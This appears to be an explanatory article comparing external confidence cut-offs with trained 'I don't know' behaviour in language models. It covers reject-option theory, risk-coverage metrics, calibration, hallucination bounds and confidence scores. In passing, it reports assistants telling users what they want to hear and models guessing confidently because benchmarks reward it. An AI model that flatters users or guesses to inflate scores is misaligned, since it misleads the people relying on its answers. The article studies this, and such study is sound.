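# Abstention in language models: external confidence thresholds compared with trained self-assessment

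## Two ways for a language model to say "I don't know"

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, for example by replying "I don't know". Without some way to make it abstain, a model tends to produce a fluent answer even when it has no reliable basis for one. Developers have two main ways to do this. They can add a component outside the model that scores each answer and withholds those with low scores, or they can train the model itself to say "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. The external method comes from older work on pattern recognition. Interest in the training method has grown with the argument that tests graded only on accuracy reward guessing.

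*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query. It gives three reasons to abstain: the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or a reply may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. External confidence thresholds deal mainly with missing knowledge. They are less suited to conflicts with human values, because a recipe for a poison can be very likely to be correct and still call for a refusal.

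Suppose a user asks, "In what year did the astronomer Ole Rømer die?" The correct answer is 1710. In a system with an external threshold, the model first drafts an answer, say 1712. A confidence estimator, which is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, gives this draft 0.6. The operator has set the cut-off at 0.75, so the system discards the draft and displays "I don't know". The model did not choose to abstain, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the user would have seen 1712.

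A model with trained abstention receives the same question and generates "I don't know" itself, without a draft to inspect or a visible score. Its developers have adjusted its weights, either with example dialogues in which "I don't know" replaces wrong answers or with rewards and penalties, until declining became the more likely output on questions like this one. In a sense the weights still contain a cut-off, but moving it usually takes more training or a different instruction in the prompt.

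Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, built both systems from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B. For the external version, they left the model unchanged and released its draft answer only if the estimated probability that it was correct exceeded a threshold. For the trained version, they trained a small set of added weights so that the model learned to choose between a short answer and "IDK".

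### When an answer is worth giving

Both systems must decide whether to answer or abstain, and the rule for making that decision is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems and a general relation between their error and rejection rates.

The rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

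p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which means

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. With L = 3, t is 0.75. The draft about Rømer, with a probability of 0.6, has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the system does better to withhold it. An answer with probability 0.9 has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. At L = 0 the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

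Authors write this rule in several ways, which can make their papers look more different than they are. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, use the points above, with λ for L. Terven and colleagues give 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. The classical literature uses losses instead of points. In the version given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the loss is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct prediction, and Chow's rule is to reject whenever the most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. Reversing the signs and adding 1 to every outcome turns these losses into 1 point for a correct prediction, t for a rejection and 0 for an error, with t = 1 − c.

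| Points for (correct, abstain, wrong) | At t = 0.75 | Gain from answering over abstaining | Gain at p = 0.6 | Gain at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −L) | (1, 0, −3) | p(1 + L) − L | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| (1, t, 0) | (1, 0.75, 0) | p − t | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| (1 − t, 0, −t) | (0.25, 0, −0.75) | p − t | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Subtracting t from every entry of (1, t, 0) gives (1 − t, 0, −t), and dividing that by 1 − t gives (1, 0, −L). Neither step changes whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected score, because both expected scores shift by the same amount and are multiplied by the same positive factor. But the division does change the size of the scores. At t = 0.9, an error loses 0.9 points under (1 − t, 0, −t) and 9 points under (1, 0, −L), so an average over several thresholds gives strict thresholds much more weight under (1, 0, −L).

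The same points can serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to a question, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and an update to the weights makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose four attempts at the Rømer question come out as 1712, 1708, 1710 and "I don't know". With L = 3, their rewards are −3, −3, 1 and 0, which average −1.25, so the update makes both the correct year and the refusal more likely. The procedure never calculates p or compares it with t. The hope is that training will still lead the model to follow Chow's rule, because no other behavior earns a higher average reward.

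An external threshold needs an explicit estimate of p, the model's chance of success, and a trained model needs some internal equivalent. Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model has access to its true chance of success. Most of the difficulty in both methods comes from estimating that chance accurately.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

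In selective prediction, a system answers some inputs and rejects others. Its results are described by coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither measure means much alone, since a system can avoid all errors by rejecting every input.

Imagine ten questions for which a model has drafted answers and an estimator has scored them. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

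| Score | Draft | Coverage if the cut-off falls just below | Risk at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.81 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 0.74 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.55 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 0.42 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

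Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve stays at zero for the first three answers, jumps at the confident error, and then climbs unevenly to 40%, the model's error rate when it answers everything. A cut-off of 0.75 releases five answers, one of them wrong. With L = 3, those five score 4 − 3 = 1 point, while all ten would score 6 − 12 = −6.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, calculate it as the plain average of the risks at each step of coverage. For the ten answers, that average is about 0.19. A perfect ordering, with all six correct drafts ahead of the four wrong ones, would give 0.11. Rejecting answers in arbitrary order gives, on average, a flat line at the overall error rate,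 which is 0.40 here. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, also uses the overall error rate as its random baseline. The invented estimator's AURC is therefore closer to that of a perfect ordering than to the random baseline.

AURC gives more weight to errors made with high confidence, which affects comparisons. An error near the top of the list adds to the risk at almost every level of coverage, and it counts most at low coverage, where there are few other answers to dilute it. In a list of ten, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight on high-confidence errors excessive. They propose dividing the number of released errors by the number of all questions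 instead of the number of released answers, so that an error's weight falls evenly with its place in the list. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the change altered the ranking of methods on five. Some users may want confident errors to count this heavily, but they should know that AURC includes this weighting.

A risk-coverage curve also requires an adjustable cut-off, which an external threshold provides. A model with trained abstention, run once on a test, gives only one pair of coverage and risk values, which is easy to misread. Suppose one system answers 30% of questions with a risk of 10%, and another answers 60% with a risk of 20%. If a correct answer scores 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t, the average score per question is coverage × (1 − risk − t). At t = 0.75, the first system scores higher, with 0.045 against 0.030. At t = 0.6, the second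 scores higher, with 0.12 against 0.09. One way to remove the ambiguity is to adjust the external cut-off until both systems answer the same share of questions, then compare their risks.

An operator may not be able to assign a cost to errors. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives: capping the risk while answering as much as possible, and minimizing the risk while keeping a minimum coverage. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs, and that only the cutoff for answering depends on the goal. The system takes the most probable answer for each input, ranks the inputs by their chance of error, and abstains on those past the cutoff, with a random choice for ties at the boundary if necessary.

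### Ranking answers well and getting the probabilities right

A confidence score can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten drafts contain 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct one scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of answers with a score near 0.8 should be correct.

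Halving all ten scores preserves their order, so AUROC and AURC do not change. But the highest score is now 0.485, the average is 0.36 although 60% of the drafts are correct, and a cut-off of 0.75 withholds every draft. Squeezing the original scores into the range from 0.9 to 1 also preserves the order, but the same cut-off then releases every draft, including the four errors. At L = 3, the total is 1 point with the original scores, 0 with the halved scores and −6 with the squeezed scores. Conversely, an estimator that assigned 0.6 to every draft would exactly match the overall frequency of correct drafts but could not help choose among them.

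Terven and colleagues observed the same separation on real answers. They asked Qwen3-14B to assess its own drafts, then used 500 other questions to fit a simple formula that converts each score into a probability. On 1,784 drafts for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the conversion left AUROC unchanged at 0.779. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.314 to 0.189. Stating 0.5 every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the raw probabilities were worse than a constant guess, even though they ranked the drafts fairly well. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage dropped from 71.0% to 20.2%, and pooled risk dropped from 35.7% to 23.0%.

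How much calibration matters therefore depends on how the operator picks the cut-off. If it is calculated from the penalty, as t = L/(1 + L), the scores have to be calibrated probabilities. Franc and colleagues show that a correct ranking is enough if the operator can tune the cut-off on questions with known answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a careful way to tune it. For each candidate cut-off, their method counts the errors among the answered held-out questions and calculates a statistical upper bound on the error rate. It then selects the most permissive cut-off whose bound stays within the allowed risk. The bound's guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the held-out ones. After a mild shift in the mix of question groups, a single cut-off chosen this way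 broke the risk limit in up to 47% of their trials.

AUROC does not account for how many of a model's answers are correct. This is not a problem when comparing two models of equal accuracy. A theorem in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) states that, in this case, one model's ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. But training a model to abstain can change its answers as well as its refusals, so a higher AUROC does not necessarily mean fewer errors for the user.

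### Mixing the two methods

An external threshold can use a trained scorer. In one system that Terven and colleagues tested, a separate set of weights learned to predict whether a draft was correct, while the answering model stayed fixed. The threshold is still external because the model that writes the answer does not decide whether the user sees it.

Che and colleagues propose combining the two approaches more closely. During training, their model answers every question and gives a probability that its answer is correct. One part of the reward is for correctness, and the other is highest, on average, when the stated probability equals the true one. Abstention happens only at deployment, when a rule outside the model withholds any answer whose stated probability is below t. The self-assessment is trained, but the operator can still raise t from 0.75 to 0.9, for example, without changing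 the weights.

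## Theory: why grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing

Under Chow's rule, a system has a reason to abstain only if wrong answers carry a penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that most tests of language models set this penalty to zero, and that this is one reason why hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, persist. A first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared as a preprint seven months earlier, in 2025.

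The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Pretraining leads the model to make false statements even if the text contains none. Later training could remove them, but tests that count only correct answers favor models that keep guessing.

### How a text generator doubles as a validity test

It isn't obvious that pretraining has to produce errors. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only recites error-free training text. But pretraining aims for a good model of language in general, and both of these are poor ones. To show that a good model will err, Kalai and colleagues relate generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid.

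Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. All the training texts are valid. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn with the same frequencies as in the training data, and half are errors, drawn with equal chances. A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The theorem then states that

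generative error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The generative error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are errors. The term δ is the gap between the share of the model's outputs with a probability above the cut-off and the share of training texts above it.

The proof considers each kind of misclassification. If the rule labels an error "valid", that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the rule labels some valid texts "error", and these make up a share q of the training data, they make up q/2 of the test. The model must then give texts below the cut-off a total probability of at least q − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.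 Adding the two cases gives the formula.

One example is a birthday that never appears in the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model that has no information but always names a date gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The rule therefore labels every date "error", including the correct date, which makes up half the test. In the version of the theorem that covers questions, the valid responses are the correct date and "I don't know", and δ is zero here. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

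The same formula explains why models rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the classification error is small and the lower bound on generation errors is low too.

Misclassification can also happen because the model is the wrong kind, not only because information is missing. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". A related theorem for questions with one correct option shows that its error rate on this pair is at least 50%. Kalai and colleagues give a more recent example in the first version of their paper. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.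 DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so a better model removed the error without abstaining.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the bound can be stated in terms of the training data. If a corpus gives Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice, and two other people's once each, then two of its ten birthday statements concern a birthday that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call this fraction, here 20%, the singleton rate.

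This rate estimates how often the model will be asked for a birthday that isn't in its training corpus. If one of the ten statements is removed at random, there is a two in ten chance that the remaining nine don't mention the person it was about. If new questions follow the same distribution as the statements, about 20% of them should concern someone missing from the corpus. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

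Nothing in the corpus helps with those questions. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses the fact that drawing the missing birthdays at random after training would make no difference. With at least 99% probability, the resulting bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and δ = 0, the model errs on at least about 19% of birthday questions. With only a million examples, the guaranteed floor drops below 8%, because the correction for sampling noise is much larger. Kalai and colleagues round the result to a simple rule: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. Strictly,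 the 20% refers to statements in the corpus and not to people. In the small corpus above, half of the four people appear only once.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't prevent these errors, because the theorem already allows for such examples. The supplement illustrates this with a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen. For each unseen question, the model abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random, which gives an error rate close to the floor. It has learned how often people decline to answer a question, which is unrelated to whether it knows the answer itself.

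The floor gives little information about facts that appear often. Country capitals have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But models are known for inventing references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because Kalai and colleagues expect most publications to be mentioned several times. They suggest that poor models may be the cause, so the singleton rate does not fully explain hallucination.

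The relationship has some experimental support. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, as the δ term allows. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the bound can be used to estimate hallucination from simple statistics of the training data, provided the model is calibrated well enough. It starts from Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version of the theorem, which counts paraphrases as one statement, so applying the theorem to a real corpus would mean counting facts by meaning.

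### What calibration means in the theorem

Calibration usually concerns the confidence that a system states or assigns to its answers, but the δ in these theorems concerns the probabilities with which a model generates texts. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance and then prints "September 10" can have a δ of zero, even though the user sees only a flat assertion. A δ of zero doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gives every text the same probability also achieves it.

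Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training texts. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the model's share of texts above the cut-off minus the training data's share, and δ is the size of this difference. If δ is not zero, either slightly raising or slightly lowering s reduces the loss, so training can still improve the model. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated, unlike the version after reinforcement learning.

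A model can avoid the errors by giving up this kind of calibration. If a model always says "I don't know" about a birthday when the training data always give a date, δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a less trivial case, a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training after pretraining.

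An external threshold can avoid the bound in the same way. The underlying model may stay calibrated and still draft false birthdays, but once the system replaces low-confidence drafts with "I don't know", the system's outputs no longer follow the training distribution.

### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong scoring

So further training, or an added threshold, could remove many of these errors. Whether developers want this depends partly on how they measure progress. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice. Suppose a question has n plausible answers and the grader would accept at least one of them. Whatever the test-taker believes, the probabilities it assigns to each answer being accepted must add up to at least 1, so the most promising answer has a probability of at least 1/n. Giving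 that answer earns at least 1/n points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

The proof doesn't depend on how the system works, so it also covers models that can search the web. Whenever a search fails, a guess still scores better than a refusal. The proof doesn't cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. For example, a question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes two people fleeing from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that the model can't tell.

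The advantage from guessing can be tiny. A model that guesses randomly at 365 birthdays it doesn't know gets about one right and 364 wrong. This adds about one point to its accuracy score, but it would mean a net loss of about 363 points if each error had a penalty of L = 1.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is in ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining.

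| Benchmarks | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Text that passes automatic checks of the instructions | None |
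| SWE-bench | A code change that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating on a 10-point scale | Partial |

Even WildBench may reward guessing. Its grading instructions assign 5 or 6 points to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem. A grader might put "I don't know" in the lower-scoring group.

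Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention matters more for some than for others. It is a natural response to an obscure science question, but less natural for an IFEval prompt that requests text with a certain number of words. Still, the sample includes several benchmarks that OpenAI and Google cited when presenting their models, so it is relevant to the authors' claim about what developers try to improve.

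OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the preprint, shows that accuracy can hide a large difference between models. It compares o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini (listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns add scores per 100 questions at different penalties.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
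|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini abstains much less often than GPT-5-mini and scores two percentage points higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per error reverses the ranking. GPT-5-mini could match o4-mini's accuracy by guessing on the questions it declined and getting only about 4% of them right. But with a penalty of one point per error (L = 1), both models score below zero on this test. A system that refused every question would beat them both, so even GPT-5-mini doesn't abstain often enough.

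A later run by Kalai and colleagues suggests that GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained. In that run, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. When the prompt told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several large school and university entrance exams use or have used. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. Kalai and colleagues also suggest telling the model how the test will score errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in existing benchmarks instead of creating more tests for hallucination.

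An open rubric might offer 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. This corresponds to a penalty of L = 3 and a threshold of 0.75. The preprint lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. The rubric for ordinary accuracy scoring is that only correct answers earn credit, "so make your best guess if unsure".

If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and a different penalty could change which model scores highest. Stating the penalty removes this problem, because a model that applies Chow's rule to the stated threshold then does best whatever the threshold is. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

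An operator can set an external cut-off to the stated t, but a model trained to abstain has to adjust its behavior to follow the instruction.

The paper proposes changing existing benchmarks because developers pay less attention to specialized ones. A model can do well on a separate hallucination test and still score lower on the many accuracy tests that decide its ranking. With open rubrics, a model can be cautious without lowering its headline score. In the paper's trial on four frontier models, a simple check for inconsistent answers raised scores under open rubrics but lowered them under plain accuracy.

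Tests with open rubrics differ from real use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore follow the rubric well in a test and still misjudge what an ordinary user needs. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstained also leave out partial answers and hedges such as "I would guess".

Models tested on Humanity's Last Exam already have to state their confidence, and the benchmark reports their calibration error, which is how far that confidence is from their accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet users who ignore the percentages still receive only wrong answers.

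### From a rational test-taker to a trained model

The proof about grading shows which strategy gives a test-taker the highest expected score. A language model does what its training has made likely, which can differ from that strategy.

Suppose a developer uses accuracy as the reward for the four attempts at the question about Rømer's death. Only the correct year earns a point, so the update makes that answer more likely and makes the two wrong years and the refusal, which all earn zero, less likely. On a question the model has almost no chance of answering, there may be no update. If each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, eight guesses all fail about 98% of the time, and every response earns zero. The direct pressure against abstaining is therefore weakest where abstaining would be most useful. If accuracy rewards teach models to guess on such questions, the habit presumably spreads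 from questions where guesses sometimes succeed. Measuring the effect requires training the same model with and without a penalty for errors.

Kalai and colleagues mostly describe a less direct effect, in which benchmark scores influence which data, architectures and algorithms developers choose, so developers may pass over a method that reduces errors if it also reduces accuracy. This is plausible, but their survey of scoring rules doesn't measure how developers make these choices. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". GPT-5-mini is also evidence against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it declined about half the questions in SimpleQA and the main leaderboards then gave no credit for declining.

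Changing the scores would not be enough either, because a model that cannot estimate its chance of being right may respond to a high penalty for wrong answers by declining to answer far too often.

### Other explanations for confident errors

In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination alongside two others, one based on human feedback and one on the limits of computation.

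Developers often train models on human judgments about which of two responses is better. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down responses that refuse or admit uncertainty, and often prefer a confident answer with a small mistake to an accurate one full of hedges. A second model learns to predict these preferences and supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, so training favors confident assertion. Müller and colleagues cite a related finding by Sharma and colleagues that five deployed assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

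This explanation may be needed to account for guessing in conversations that don't resemble exams. It also describes a stronger incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring gives a refusal and an error the same score, while a rater who prefers a plausible error scores the refusal lower. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both effects could be real, since a rater can recognize a well-known conspiracy theory but may be unable to check an obscure date. If raters are a large part of the problem, open rubrics on benchmarks will fix only some of it, and developers would also have to change their instructions to raters.

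In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to argue more broadly that no language model can be free of hallucination. In a proof modeled on Cantor's diagonal argument, they list all possible models and all possible questions, and define the truth so that the correct answer to question i differs from model i's answer. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. They also use the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. If a model made only finitely many errors on such questions, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem. Turing proved that no such program exists, so the model must make infinitely many errors.

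Both proofs count any response other than the correct answer as a hallucination. In the halting proof, the model can only answer yes or no. In the diagonal proof, the model can say "I don't know", but this counts as wrong, as it would on a test graded on accuracy alone. If "I don't know" is treated as a separate outcome, the proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that it has to say anything false. The database and calculator described by Kalai and colleagues cannot answer many questions, but they never hallucinate. Mohsin and colleagues themselves write that refusing such a question "reveals incompleteness". In selective prediction terms, zero risk at full coverage is impossible, which is a good reason to allow abstention.

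Companies may also have commercial reasons to avoid refusals. According to *The Polite Liar*, reward models learn to favor the comprehensive answers that users expect. A company that ignored these expectations could lose customers to a competitor whose model always answers, even if every leaderboard switched to open rubrics.

The cost of annoying a user can be added to Chow's rule. Suppose each "I don't know" costs c points. Answering then pays when p(1 + L) − L > −c, so the threshold becomes

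t = (L − c)/(1 + L).

With an error penalty of L = 3 and a refusal penalty of c = 1, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If a refusal is penalized as much as an error, the threshold falls to zero, as in accuracy scoring. So the commercial objection is a good argument for a lower threshold in casual use, but it justifies answering everything only if users mind a refusal at least as much as a false answer. Kalai and colleagues likewise say that the harm from an error depends on the context. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

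There is little evidence here on how users weigh refusals against errors. Müller and colleagues had 193 people write prompts intended to elicit hallucinations and rate the systems from −1 to +1. Participants gave factual accuracy 0.34 and non-deceptive presentation only 0.09, which suggests that misleading confidence bothers users too. But the researchers didn't ask how many refusals participants would accept for fewer errors.

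## Measurements of external confidence thresholds

A developer builds an external threshold by having the model draft an answer, scoring the draft, converting the score into a probability with a formula fitted on held-out questions, and setting a cut-off below which the system abstains. These steps don't change the answering model, so any improvement depends on how well the score separates correct drafts from wrong ones.

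The conversion formula can be simple. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and found them poorly calibrated after training on human feedback. Dividing the models' log-scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86.

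### Four ways to score an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each. The simplest confidence score is the sum or average of the logarithms of these probabilities. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is −0.80 and the average is −0.40. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage that averaging removes. But both scores reflect doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the facts. A model that always gives 1710 as the year of Rømer's death may still divide its probability between "1710", "in 1710" and "He died in 1710".

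Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True), which scores a model's draft answer using a new prompt. The prompt repeats the question, shows the draft as a "proposed answer" and offers the options "True" and "False". The score is the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next output. P(True) is a mixed case because the threshold is external but the score is the model's assessment of its own work.

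Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help P(True) rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and long mathematical solutions. A model's own answers may be unusually hard for it to judge because it only writes answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability. In line with this explanation, models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

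Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question several times. A second model treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it with ten samples per question.

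Suppose ten answers to the question about Rømer's death fall into four groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share q | −q × log₂ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| He died in 1710 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| He died in 1712 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| He died in 1708 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| He died in 1644 (his year of birth) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The entropy is the sum of the last column, about 1.57 bits. According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), it is zero if all samples agree and log₂ N if all N samples differ in meaning, which is 3.32 bits for ten samples. An operator with a cut-off of 1 bit would withhold the answer here. If the six correct answers were all worded differently, an entropy calculated over exact wordings would be much higher, even though those answers give the same year.

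This count needs only the text of the answers, so it works even if the provider hides the token probabilities. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. In both versions, the score describes the question rather than a particular draft, so the entropy would still be 1.57 bits if the draft awaiting release said 1712.

The method can wrongly separate answers that agree. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked about the launch of a television service and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method made two groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. To handle long answers, in this case biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and calculated the entropy of new answers to those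 questions.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. To train one, the developer collects drafts, grades them, and fits the classifier to predict the grades. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) averages one layer's activations over all tokens of the answer and feeds the result to the classifier. A probe can also work before the answer is complete. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains one with about 10,000 parameters to estimate, after every token, whether the final answer will be correct. The system stops writing when the estimate falls below the cut-off, which saves the computation needed to finish a bad solution.

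| Score | Extra work per question | What the developer needs | Where the judgment comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Almost none | Access to token probabilities | The model's probabilities while writing |
| P(True) | One short additional prompt | Access to the probability of "True"; preferably solved examples | The model's assessment of its own draft |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus comparisons between them | A model that compares meanings | Agreement among the model's answers |
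| Probe | A very small calculation | Access to activations, plus graded drafts for training | A classifier that learned from the grades |

Researchers have looked for versions of semantic entropy that need less computation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, which avoids the entailment checks. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict the entropy from the model's activations, so the system doesn't have to generate ten answers.

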